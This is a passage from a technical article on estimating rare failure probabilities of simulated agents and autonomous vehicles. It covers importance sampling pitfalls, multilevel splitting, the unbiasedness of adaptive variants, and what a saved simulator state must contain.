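### When a stronger adversary gives a worse estimate

In the gust example, a gust probability of 0.8 worked well, but 0.9 gave an infinite variance. Counting the paths that take a long time to end gives the limit between these two values.

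Every path to failure has nine more gusts than calm steps, so a path with k calm steps has k + 9 gusts. There is 1 such path for k = 0, and there are 8 for k = 1, 43 for k = 2 and 196 for k = 3. For large k, adding one more calm step and one more gust multiplies the number of paths by about 4cos²(π/10) ≈ 3.618, the growth rate per two steps for walks confined to positions 1 to 9.

The average squared contribution of a run is the sum of p²/q over all failing paths. With gust probability θ in the simulator, each extra pair multiplies a path's term in that sum by

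(0.2 × 0.8)²/(θ(1 − θ)) = 0.0256/(θ(1 − θ)).

The sum is finite only if the growth in the number of paths does not outrun the change in each term, so

3.618 × 0.0256/(θ(1 − θ)) < 1, or θ(1 − θ) > 0.0926.

For a raised gust probability, this means θ must stay below about 0.897. At θ = 0.9 the product is 1.03, so each additional pair adds slightly more to the variance than the one before.

| Gust probability in the simulator | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 10 per cent relative error |
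|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75 per cent | 34 |
| 0.85 | 82 per cent | 60 |
| 0.88 | 86 per cent | 270 |
| 0.89 | 88 per cent | 840 |
| 0.895 | 88 per cent | 3,700 |
| 0.90 | 89 per cent | no number is enough |

A tester who looked only at the share of failures would see steady improvement. As the corridor gets longer and the distance to failure grows, the factor rises from 3.618 towards 4 and the highest safe gust probability falls further, towards 0.884.

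At 0.9 the variance is infinite, but the divergence D(q* ‖ q) is only 0.63, and an estimate from 1,000 runs is typically within about 5 per cent of the true rate. The tester can't trust the error bar, however, because the measured spread doesn't account for long paths missing from the batch.

At a gust probability of 0.99, five out of six batches of 1,000 runs give an estimate that is about 40 per cent too low on average, because they contain no failures with three or more extra pairs. About two in five of the agent's true failures are of this kind, and each has a relative weight of at least 830. A single one in a batch would add more than 80 per cent of the true rate to the estimate, so this proposal badly fails Beh and colleagues' condition.

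### Effective sample size and efficiency

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size. Write yᵢ for the contribution of run i, which is its weight if it fails and zero if it doesn't. Then

effective sample size = (Σ yᵢ)²/Σ yᵢ².

If 100 runs fail with equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 100. If 99 of them have weight 1 and the last has weight 99, the ESS is about 4. The estimated relative error is √(1/ESS − 1/N), where N is the total number of simulated runs, so an ESS of 100 guarantees an estimated relative error below 10 per cent.

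The effective sample size reflects only the weights that turned up in the sample. The adversary that sends a gust at every step has the largest possible effective sample size, although it misses most of the failure probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance for the same reason. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) introduces new diagnostics for suboptimal proposals.

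Theorists use two standards to judge how a method performs as the failure probability μ shrinks. A method has bounded relative error if a fixed number of runs keeps the relative error below a fixed bound however small μ becomes. Logarithmic efficiency is a weaker standard that allows the required number of runs to grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ. Plain Monte Carlo meets neither standard because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to 1/μ.

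The swapped gusts have bounded relative error. Moving the failure position from 10 to 100 lowers the failure rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and 34 runs are still enough. With a gust probability of 0.85, the tester would need only about 7,000 runs at position 100, even though this choice is not logarithmically efficient, because each added position multiplies the average squared relative weight by 1.043. Both standards describe the limit as failures become ever rarer, so they can be poor guides to a particular test.

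*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, shifting the mean to the most likely failure point is logarithmically efficient, but its relative error still grows slowly as failures get rarer. For a single Gaussian threshold, a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 540 runs when the failure rate is one in a million and about 3,700 when it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper's test case was a small random system simulated over 2,000 steps with 4,000 Gaussian inputs, where the estimated probabilities went down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. Correcting for the curvature of the failure boundary removed the growth in relative error.

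The guarantee depends on there being one dominant way to fail. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases where the shift that theory recommends gives an estimator whose variance falls too slowly or grows as failure becomes rarer, or is infinite.

A shift that seems sensible can work badly for the crosswind agent, which fails in a strong wind from either side. Suppose its limits are 4 on the right and −4.2 on the left. The most likely failure is then at 4, but shifting the mean there gives any failure from the left a weight of at least 6 × 10¹⁰ and makes the variance about 80 billion times that of plain Monte Carlo. As with the fitted single-peak proposal, the tester will see only failures from the right, and the estimate will be about 30 per cent too low.

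In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise failing inputs, used an optimiser to list the locally most likely failure points in the region the network had learned, and placed a Gaussian peak at each point in the sampling distribution. They reported needing 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling for a relative error of 10 per cent, and over 600 times fewer when testing a traffic-sign classifier. The optimiser searches only the learned region, so a failure mode that the network missed may get no peak.

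### Weighting fewer disturbances

The simplest remedy is to stop multiplying likelihood ratios once the agent has failed. Some simulators continue to a fixed length after a failure, but the disturbances after it can't change the outcome. Given everything up to the failure, the later ratios average exactly 1, so dropping them leaves the expected estimate unchanged and can only reduce its variance. If a failure occurs by the 20th of 200 widened disturbances, dropping the other 180 ratios reduces the average squared weight by a factor of about 6,800. This works only if later disturbances can't undo the failure, so it doesn't apply when a run counts as a failure only if the agent is in a bad state at the end.

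Dropping the likelihood ratios for disturbances after the failure does not help when the failure takes a long time to develop. The tester then has to leave more of the disturbances before the failure at their nominal probabilities.

One way is to shift the means along a few directions, but the direction has to be right. For the threshold of 4, Beh and colleagues' formulas imply that a shift 30 degrees off the best direction multiplies the required sample size by about 9, and one 60 degrees off by about 800, even when the shift has the best length for its direction. These factors grow quickly as failures become rarer.

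Finding the direction from data is hard when there are many dimensions. If the tester fits 1,000 separate means to 100 failing runs, random errors in the means add about 5 to the divergence, which multiplies the required sample size by about 150. Fitting only eight directions adds 0.04, but those directions must include the one that causes failures.

Fitting the proposal's width along with its mean can give the estimate infinite variance. Keeping the nominal width avoids this. For the threshold of 4, the Gaussian closest to the failing runs has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Its divergence from the failing runs is small in any number of dimensions, so Beh and colleagues' theory predicts good typical estimates. But the estimate's variance is infinite, because strong disturbances are much rarer under the narrow proposal than among real failures. A disturbance of 6 would have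 a weight about 50 billion times the failure rate. When Li and colleagues compared their methods with a cross-entropy proposal fitted in an eight-dimensional subspace, they plotted medians of 20 repetitions because a few gave very large errors.

Searching a low-dimensional parameter space is a related remedy. Having few parameters makes the proposal easier to fit, but the weights are limited only if the proposal alters few random inputs. The 20 per cent widening, for example, has only one parameter, and that doesn't limit its weights. Uesato and colleagues' driving test altered only the 12 numbers that described the track, so each weight contained only 12 ratios. This approach leaves failures caused by bad luck later in the run as rare as before.

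### Altering only the critical moments

In traffic, crashes often result entirely from unlucky events later in the run. At highway speed, a 25-kilometre trip takes more than 8,000 steps of a tenth of a second, and at each step every nearby car can brake, accelerate or change lanes. Altering the probabilities of all these choices would make the weights useless, but a crash usually depends on only a few of them.

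*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to vehicle testing. The surrounding cars follow a model fitted to recorded human driving, except at critical moments, when a selected car may make an adversarial manoeuvre with a learned probability. At all other moments the ratio p/q is 1, so only the critical moments affect the weight. The method identifies these moments using a deliberately cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.

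The adversary was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Ordinary training gets little information from the data because hardly any steps affect whether a crash happens. "Dense" training deletes the non-critical steps and joins the rest together. In a simpler task, where the adversary only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The adversary learned to cause more crashes with dense training but made no progress with ordinary training.

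Joining the steps matters because a crash can have causes several seconds apart. In one example, a car cut in and made the agent brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into the agent. The 28 steps in between were uncritical.

The researchers also found that a stronger adversary gave a worse estimate. When they collected training data with the adversary being trained, it caused crashes in a growing share of runs, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. They therefore collected the data with a separate, fixed policy.

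The table shows how many tests each method needed for a 90 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 per cent, which corresponds to a relative error of about 18 per cent.

| Test | Plain testing | Critical moments altered | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
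| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These counts exclude the simulation used to train the adversary. That extra simulation is easier to justify if the tester can reuse the adversary. Without retraining, the same adversary also gave accurate estimates for a second driving system and reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000.

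The weights still varied considerably. On the 400-metre highway, 0.321 per cent of the altered tests ended in a crash, so 91,000 tests contained about 290 crashes. Plain testing needs only 30 crashes for the same precision, so each weighted crash gave about a tenth as much information as an ordinary one. This is why the altered tests crashed 20,000 times as often but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100.

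Feng and colleagues checked the highway estimate against 234 million plain simulations, and the two agreed within the precision of the test. At a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, those simulations contained only about 37 crashes, which gives them a relative error of about 16 per cent, too large to reveal a moderate bias. The largest savings have weaker support because they come from track tests, in which a real Lincoln sedan drove among virtual cars. Nobody could run 20 million plain tests on the tracks to check the result, so the plain-testing figures there are calculated.

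If the criticality measure fails to flag a critical moment, the estimate stays unbiased, but crashes that begin there remain as rare as in ordinary traffic, and a test of a few hundred runs will almost certainly contain none of them. A cautious measure marks too many moments as critical, which makes such omissions less likely but lengthens the products of weights.

The risk score in He and colleagues' 2026 robot test plays a similar role, but it is a neural network's prediction and isn't guaranteed to err on the side of caution, so it could more easily miss a critical moment. There appears to be no comparable public check of this method against plain simulation for a driving system from 2025 or 2026.

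## Multilevel splitting

The methods described so far make failures common by changing the disturbance probabilities, so every estimate depends on the ratio p/q. Multilevel splitting keeps the original probabilities. It divides the path to failure into stages that are each fairly common, measures the share of runs that complete each stage, and multiplies the shares.

Let E₁, E₂ and so on be increasingly dangerous events, ending with failure, E_K, and suppose a run can reach each event only after reaching the one before. Then

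μ = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(E_K | E_{K−1}).

If six stages each succeed one time in ten, μ is one in a million, but about 5,400 runs per stage bring the relative error to 10 per cent. Measuring P(E₂ | E₁) requires runs that have already reached E₁, though, and hardly any runs reach the later events on their own. Splitting produces the runs needed for each stage by copying those that completed the previous one.

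The disturbances still come from the nominal model, so the tester has no proposal density to compute and no weights that could become unstable over a long run. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, calls importance sampling "intrusive" because it modifies the process, whereas splitting can use a complex simulator as it is. If the tester copies runs partway through, even the nominal density is unnecessary, and a generator of realistic gusts or traffic is enough, even if it can't compute the probability of its output.

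### Copying runs or copying inputs

Splitting in time copies a run when it enters a more dangerous state. For example, when a simulated robot leans more than 5 degrees, the tester saves the simulator's state, starts several copies from it, and lets each continue with its own new disturbances. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the method to communication networks. At each threshold, it stores a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to restart.

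The other form, which engineers call subset simulation, copies complete inputs. It treats a run as a function of one long vector containing all the disturbances. The tester keeps the vectors that led to the most dangerous runs, copies them, and changes the copies slightly using Markov chain Monte Carlo moves that preserve the nominal distribution. If a changed vector produces a run that falls below the current danger threshold, the tester rejects the change. This form only requires a simulator that can run from the beginning with a given input.

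The choice between splitting in time and perturbing the whole vector of random inputs depends on when randomness enters the run. If the weather and the other drivers' habits are random but everything after the start is deterministic, a copy restarted halfway will repeat its parent exactly, so splitting in time gains nothing. If new disturbances arrive at each of several thousand steps, restarting halfway is the natural choice, because perturbing the whole vector would also alter the early steps, and the run might never reach the dangerous situation again.

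### The gust example in nine stages

In the gust example, each position above the start can serve as a threshold. Stage i begins at position i and succeeds if the agent reaches i + 1 before it recovers at 0. A run from position i has to pass i + 1 on its way to failure, so h(i) is the chance of completing the stage times h(i + 1). The chance of completing it is therefore

h(i)/h(i + 1) = (4ⁱ − 1)/(4ⁱ⁺¹ − 1).

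| Stage | Chance of success | Average steps per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.238 | 2.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.247 | 3.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.249 | 4.6 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.250 | 10.8 |

The intermediate values of h cancel in the product of all nine chances, which leaves h(1)/h(10) = μ.

With n run segments in each stage, the measured share of successful segments in a stage with success probability pᵢ has a relative variance of (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢn). When these variances are small, the relative variance of the product is close to their sum, (4 + 3.2 + 3.05 + …)/n = 28.3/n. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 2,800 segments per stage, or about 25,000 in total, compared with 35 million plain runs for the same error.

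Most segments are longer than a typical plain run, so splitting reduces the number of simulated steps by a smaller factor, about 390. Sampling with the swapped gusts took about 400 times fewer steps than splitting. But finding those gusts took algebra or a fitting procedure, whereas splitting only requires knowing that higher positions are more dangerous.

Splitting also works well for rarer failures. Putting failure at position 100 lowers the rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ and requires 99 stages of about 30,000 segments each, or roughly 3 million segments in total. The computation required grows with the square of ln(1/μ), much more slowly than any power of 1/μ.

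Very small samples can fail obviously by giving an estimate of zero. With ten segments per stage, there is a 45 per cent chance that no segments survive one of the nine stages, which makes the estimate zero. The method remains unbiased because the nonzero estimates are too high on average.

### Letting the runs set the thresholds

With a real agent, it's hard to know in advance where the thresholds should go. If they are too far apart, hardly any run gets from one to the next, and if they are too close together, the tester simulates more stages than necessary. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets them during the simulation. It needs a score for how dangerous a state is, which the literature calls the importance function. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, give this version for splitting in time:

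1. Run the agent N times under the nominal model until each run fails or recovers, and record the highest score each run reached.
2. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these highest scores. Discard every run that never got above it. The number discarded, K, is at least k and can be larger if several runs tie.
3. For each discarded run, pick a survivor at random, copy it up to the first moment its score exceeded the threshold, and continue with fresh disturbances.
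4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by (N − K)/N.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold passes a level that every failing run must exceed. Then multiply by the share of the current runs that actually failed.

The last factor is needed because a run can score highly and still recover. In one of the paper's illustrations, all 20 final runs passed the last level, but only six reached the target.

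In the ideal case, the precision follows from counting replacements. Suppose k is 1, no two runs ever tie, and each replacement is an independent draw from all the runs that exceed the threshold. Each replacement then lowers the probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of about 1 − 1/N on average. The number of replacements needed to reach failure, J, has a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both N · ln(1/μ). The estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ, or about e^(−J/N), so its relative variance is approximately

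−ln(μ)/N.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and 1,000 runs, the relative variance is 20.7/1,000, which gives a relative error of about 14 per cent. The algorithm makes about 20,700 replacements. Plain Monte Carlo would need 48 billion runs for the same precision.

Bréhier notes that fixed thresholds approach the same variance if there are very many of them and they are equally hard to pass, so in this ideal setting the tester loses nothing by not knowing where to put them. A larger k means fewer rounds, each with more replacements that can run in parallel.

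The formula describes the spread well only when N is much larger than ln(1/μ). With ten runs and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, a typical estimate is about a third of the true rate, because occasional very high estimates raise the average to the true rate.

### Why the failure value function is the ideal score

If the score is h, all states at a threshold have the same chance of ending in failure, so it makes no difference which survivors the tester copies. The only randomness left is in how many runs complete each stage. (In discrete time, this is only approximately true, because runs can jump slightly past a threshold.) *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) describes h as the optimal importance function for both splitting and importance sampling. In chemistry, h is called the committor function and is the probability that a molecule reaches its product state before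 returning to its starting state.

Splitting uses the score only to rank states, so it doesn't need the actual values of h. In the gust example, the distance-based guess s/10 made a terrible proposal, but as a splitting score it works exactly as well as h because both put the ten positions in the same order.

Distance is a less reliable guide when the state has more than one dimension. Two cars driving side by side at the same speed are safe a metre or two apart, while a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead may be impossible to avoid. A tester who scores states by the distance to the nearest vehicle will copy the harmless runs and discard the dangerous ones. The time remaining also matters if runs have a time limit. A robot leaning by 8 degrees with 20 seconds left may be more likely to fall than one leaning by 10 degrees with one second left.

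Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters on a standard test problem. A randomly moving particle starts in one valley of an energy landscape and has to reach another valley through either an upper or a lower channel before it falls back. They repeated the algorithm 2 million times, with 100 runs in each repetition, at a noise level that made the probability of success about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. The table compares two scores, and its percentages exclude repetitions that gave an estimate of zero.

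| Score | Repetitions using only the upper channel | Their average estimate | Repetitions using only the lower channel | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 45 per cent | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 52 per cent | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Horizontal position | 0.08 per cent | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 98 per cent | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Both scores give unbiased estimates, but with horizontal position, about three quarters of the average comes from fewer than one repetition in a thousand. A tester who runs the algorithm once will almost certainly report about a third of the true probability, and a hundred repetitions have a 92 per cent chance of including none that used only the upper channel. Two runs at the same horizontal position get the same score even if they are in different channels and have very different chances of getting across.

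The third score, closeness to the target, did no better. In a harder version of the problem, leaving out the 100 largest of 6 million estimates lowered the average by a factor of ten. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias", a known problem with splitting methods in which the estimates look too low and their measured spread is too small to reveal this.

The estimate is unbiased for any score, so a tester can check it by running the algorithm with several scores and seeing whether the results agree. In the hardest version of the two-channel problem, the confidence intervals for the three scores still didn't overlap after 6 million repetitions, which showed that even 6 million was too few.

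### Copies with few ancestors

The formula for fixed stages, which sums (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢn) over the stages, treats the segments in each stage as independent. But copies of a run share its history, and after many rounds of copying, most of the original runs have no descendants left. In one example from the 2015 paper, all 20 final runs came from two ancestors. In the gust example, with 100 segments per stage, the failures typically descend from about five of the first 100 runs. Shared ancestry doesn't make the formula less accurate there, because every run enters a given stage in exactly the same state.

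The states of a real agent differ in ways that the score may not capture. Suppose that one in a hundred runs that pass the first threshold has a stuck sensor, and that these runs go on to fail with probability 0.1, compared with 10⁻⁵ for the others. The stuck sensor then accounts for 99 per cent of failures. If 50 runs pass the threshold, there is a 60 per cent chance that none has the fault. In that case, copying the 50 survivors into 1,000 runs doesn't add the missing fault, so the estimate will be about a hundred times too low. The later stages can still have plenty of survivors, and the formula will give a small estimated error.

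A tester can see the true spread only by repeating the whole algorithm from the first stage, and only if some of the repetitions include the fault. Using more runs in the first stages also helps, since that is when the algorithm loses this kind of variety.

Missing one failure mode doesn't always ruin the estimate. The crosswind agent, for example, fails in a strong wind from either side. Suppose a splitting algorithm scores runs by wind strength and, after the first stage, happens to keep only survivors with wind from the right. The first stage has already counted both sides. Because the sides are symmetrical, the share of right-hand runs that pass each later threshold is the same as it would be for both sides together, so multiplying the shares from all the stages still gives the full failure rate. The channels in the two-channel problem weren't symmetrical, so losing one changed the estimate.

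### Which versions are unbiased

For splitting in time, Bréhier and colleagues proved that the adaptive estimate is unbiased for any score, any number of runs and any k, even though the algorithm uses the same runs to set the thresholds and compute the estimate. The proof works because the algorithm can determine whether a run has stayed below a threshold without using anything that happens after the run crosses it, so the survivors still behave like fresh nominal runs beyond the threshold.

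The result depends on handling ties correctly. In the gust example, four fifths of the first runs never get above position 1, so they tie. The correct algorithm discards them all at once and multiplies the estimate by about 0.2. An incorrect version might discard one tied run at a time, multiply the estimate by (N − 1)/N, and let the replacement start from any run that has reached the threshold, including the tied ones. Most replacements then tie again, and discarding each of these multiplies the estimate by (N − 1)/N again. With many runs, this version gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than five million times too low.

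Bréhier and colleagues tested two faulty treatments of ties on a random walk with a success probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. One gave about half the true value, and the other gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², 86 times too low. The bias disappears as the simulator's time step shrinks, because ties become rare. But many agents are simulated with coarse time steps or have scores that take only a few values.

When the tester copies whole disturbance vectors, the proof no longer applies. A perturbed copy resembles its parent throughout, so a copy that stays below the next threshold carries information about a parent that exceeds it. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the estimate is unbiased for any k if each replacement is an exact, independent draw from the conditional distribution. Testers can rarely draw such replacements,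 so they use a limited number of perturbation moves instead.

| Version | Bias |
|---|---|
| In time, thresholds fixed in advance | None |
| In time, adaptive thresholds, ties handled correctly | None |
| Whole vectors, fixed thresholds, moves that preserve the conditional distribution | None |
| Whole vectors, adaptive thresholds, exact independent replacements | None |
| Whole vectors, adaptive thresholds, perturbed copies | Of order 1/N, larger if the moves explore slowly |

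A bias of order 1/N matters little in a single large run, because the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N and is usually much larger. The bias matters more if the tester averages thousands of small runs, for instance to spread the work over many computers, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

### A driver-assistance system on a simulated highway

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting over whole disturbance vectors to OpenPilot, a commercial system made by Comma AI. OpenPilot is open-source software that steers a car and controls its speed on the highway. At the time, it had been used for more than 10 million miles of driving. The researchers adapted it to run in the CARLA driving simulator, keeping its neural networks for vision and its planning software.

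Each simulation lasted at most 10 seconds and put OpenPilot among five other cars on a highway about a kilometre long. The disturbances were the starting positions and speeds, the weather, and the behaviour of the other drivers. The driver models came from the framework that O'Kelly and colleagues used for Interstate 80. A single draw there set 404 network weights, so the disturbance vector probably had hundreds of dimensions here too. The score was again the smallest time-to-collision, and a run counted as a failure if that time fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

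The failure rate was about one in 10,000 simulations. A 10-second run at an average speed of 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this rate equals about one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues ran about 160,000 plain simulations as a reference. These would contain about 16 failures at this rate, which gives the reference estimate a relative error of around 25 per cent.

With 450 starting runs, splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with the same number of plain simulations. Plain simulation did better for events more common than about one in a thousand. In the ideal case, 450 runs with one simulation per replacement would reduce the variance about a hundredfold at this failure rate. The perturbation moves probably account for much of the difference, because each replacement can take several simulations and the copies stay correlated.

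The paper's main claim, that it needs two orders of magnitude fewer simulations, depends on a further step. The researchers trained a normalising flow on the failures found by splitting and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This produced about a thousand times as many failures as plain simulation and reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even after counting the simulations used for splitting. But because the flow was trained only on those failures, it may sample too rarely from any that splitting missed.

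Norden and colleagues state that adaptive splitting is unbiased, citing the 2014 analysis by Bréhier and colleagues. That analysis requires exact conditional sampling, but in the OpenPilot study Norden's team replaced discarded runs by copying survivors and perturbing them for a fixed number of steps. Bréhier wrote in 2015 that his idealised analysis, which builds on the 2014 one, does not apply to this kind of approximation. The later proof for splitting in time doesn't cover it either. The claim is therefore unproven, and a bias of order 1/N is the most one can expect. With 450 runs, this is probably small compared with the random error, which would be about 14 per cent even in the ideal case.

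A larger risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method can miss failure modes if it uses too few samples or its perturbation moves don't reach far enough. The method found four groups of failures, one for each combination of weather (direct sunlight or heavy rain) and relative speed (low or high). In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner used this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing the vision system or the planner separately would not have revealed the problem.

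The rate is for a modified version of OpenPilot. The simulator had no radar, though most cars with OpenPilot used it, and the tests left out the feature that disengages the system when the driver stops paying attention. Radar might have prevented some of the crashes.

### Learning the score

The ideal score h is unknown for complex systems, so recent work trains neural networks to approximate it. As with learned proposals, the difficulty is that ordinary simulation produces hardly any examples of the rare event. *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) addresses this by training a generative model to produce states between a molecule's starting and final states, where training data is most needed.

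Pigeon and colleagues use splitting to generate the network's training data. Splitting with a rough score produces some successful runs, the network learns a better approximation of h from them, and the next round of splitting uses this approximation as its score. To begin, the method needs only definitions of the starting and final states, which for an agent would be recovery and failure.

These studies come from molecular simulation, but the approach should suit agents well. Splitting in time gives unbiased estimates even with a poor score, provided the tester fixes the score before the final runs. The score only has to rank situations by danger, as the risk model that He and colleagues trained for their walking robot does, and doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. That model could still fail as horizontal position did if it gave equal scores to states with very different chances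 of failure.

Researchers have also applied splitting to language models. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues splits in time, while *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Adaptive splitting gave fewer estimates of exactly zero than the alternatives and was often more accurate when the evaluation penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. The paper also introduces an accuracy measure that can penalise the two differently, which is useful because underestimating a failure rate is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

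Evaluators sometimes test each milestone of an agent's long task separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which aims to certify the risk of a whole campaign of actions, notes that estimating a rare probability from intermediate states is the idea behind multilevel splitting. The product of the milestone success rates equals the overall probability of success only if each stage starts from states that the agent itself reached, in the proportions in which it reaches them. For example, an evaluator might test the second half of a computer break-in from a prepared machine. An agent that got there by itself might have set off alarms or lost track of its passwords, which could make it much less likely to finish.

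## Saving, copying and restarting simulator states

Splitting in time gives correct estimates only if each possible future is as likely for a copied run as it was for the original when it was copied. The tester therefore has to find and save everything that influences the rest of the run.

### What a copy must contain

The *Simulation* page in the manual for MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in robotics, lists the physical state that a copy must include. This state includes positions and velocities, the time, the forces and controls currently applied, the internal activation of some actuators (such as models of biological muscles), and a buffer of past control and sensor values for modelling delays. It also includes the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver for contact forces uses as its initial guess. Two simulations of the same model that agree on all of this will take identical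 next steps.

This list is not complete. MuJoCo keeps the masses of objects in a separate model description, so a tester who draws a random payload at the start of each run has to save the payload too. MuJoCo can also let motionless objects "sleep" to save computation. The usual loading functions wake them, and only copying the entire data structure keeps them asleep. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes a similar choice for that simulator, between a fast snapshot of the moving parts and a full copy of the scene that continues exactly as the original would.

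The rest of the state usually sits in other programs.

| Part of the state | Example | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | A filter that estimates speed from past readings | The agent restarts knowing nothing of the run so far |
| Other actors' intentions | A driver who has decided to overtake | The driver decides again |
| Queued events | A braking command still on its way to the wheels | The command never arrives |
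| Values drawn at the start | Road friction | Every copy gets the default value |
| The random-number generator | The source of future gusts | The tester can't replay the run exactly |

Some omissions from a saved state matter only for exact replay. According to MuJoCo's manual, leaving out the solver's first guess changes the next state very slightly, but any difference grows over time, especially when objects touch. The copy then follows a different path from the original, but its possible futures have practically the same probabilities, so the estimate should hardly change. Leaving out a delayed braking command, however, does change those probabilities.

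### What a missing memory does to the estimate

Suppose the gust agent uses a filter to estimate its position, and each gust unsettles the filter for one step. On the step after a gust, weaker gusts can also push the agent up, so its chance of moving up is 0.4. On all other steps, including the first, the chance is still 0.2. This agent fails once in 1,535 runs.

The tester runs splitting with one stage per position but saves only the position, so every copy starts with a settled filter. The filter should be unsettled at the start of every stage after the first, because a run can enter a new stage only by moving up. In the last stage, 33 per cent of segments succeed instead of 50 per cent. The errors multiply over the stages, and the estimate converges to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 31 times too low.

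The software reports no error, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Losing the agent's memory on restart can also make the estimate too high, for example if a driving policy forgets a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van.

A tester can catch such omissions by saving a run partway, letting the original continue, and then restarting the copy with the same random numbers. The two runs should match at every step. In the example, a copy saved just after a gust has a 20 per cent chance of diverging from the original on its first step, so 20 such tests would all miss the omission about 1 per cent of the time.

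### The same disturbances or fresh ones

Although this test must give the copy the same disturbances as the original, splitting must give each copy new ones. If the tester also restores the random-number generator, every copy repeats its parent and adds no information. In the original gust example, the estimate is then zero unless one of the first 2,800 runs would have reached position 10 without copying, and the chance of that is 0.8 per cent.

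Each copy needs its own new seed (the number that starts the generator), not one shared by all the copies. In the gust example, all segments in a stage start from the same position, so with the same seed they all succeed or all fail. If this happens in every stage, the estimate is 1 with probability 1/349,525 and 0 otherwise. The tester then simulates between 2,800 and about 25,000 segments, depending on how many stages succeed, but learns only as much as from one ordinary run.

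The right place to set the seed isn't always obvious. TorchSim, which simulates atoms, keeps its random-number generator inside the saved state, so changing the program's global seed doesn't affect the generator. A tester who copied a saved state and changed only the global seed could get identical continuations.

Copies of a run should use fresh randomness only for what is still undetermined. A driver's temperament or the weather, if drawn at the start, has to stay the same. The time of a queued event can sometimes be redrawn. Suppose a pedestrian is scheduled to step into the road at a random time, uniformly distributed over the first 10 seconds, and the tester copies the run at 8 seconds, before the pedestrian has stepped out. The copies can keep the scheduled time. If nothing else in the run depends on that time, they can instead draw a new one uniformly between 8 and 10 seconds, which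 makes the copies more varied. Drawing a new delay of 0 to 10 seconds from the moment of copying would be wrong, because the pedestrian would then step out in the next 2 seconds with probability 0.2 instead of 1.

### When nothing random is left

Splitting in time does not help if all the randomness is in the initial condition, because every copy repeats its parent. The failure value function h is then 0 or 1 in every complete state, so the estimate is no better than plain Monte Carlo with the first batch of runs.

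A tester might add artificial noise, such as small random forces on the wheels, to make the copies differ. Splitting then works, but it estimates the failure rate of a different system. Suppose an agent fails if the wind at the start, a standard Gaussian variable, is above 4, which gives a failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the tester adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the wind during the run, the rate rises to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the original rate. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate is only 9 per cent too high, but the copies differ much less from their parents, so splitting helps less. In other systems, noise could lower the rate, for instance by disturbing a vibration that has to build up before the agent fails.

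None of this is a problem if the noise is real. Wheels, for example, slip unpredictably, and if the nominal model left this out, adding it at a realistic strength improves the model. If the noise is not real, it is better to perturb the initial conditions, as in the whole-vector form of splitting.

### Replaying from the start

Many simulators can't save a complete state. The tester can instead store the disturbances of each run, replay them from the start up to the branching point, and then switch to new ones. A random seed can replace a long list of disturbances. A copy of a copy needs several seeds and the step at which each one is first used.

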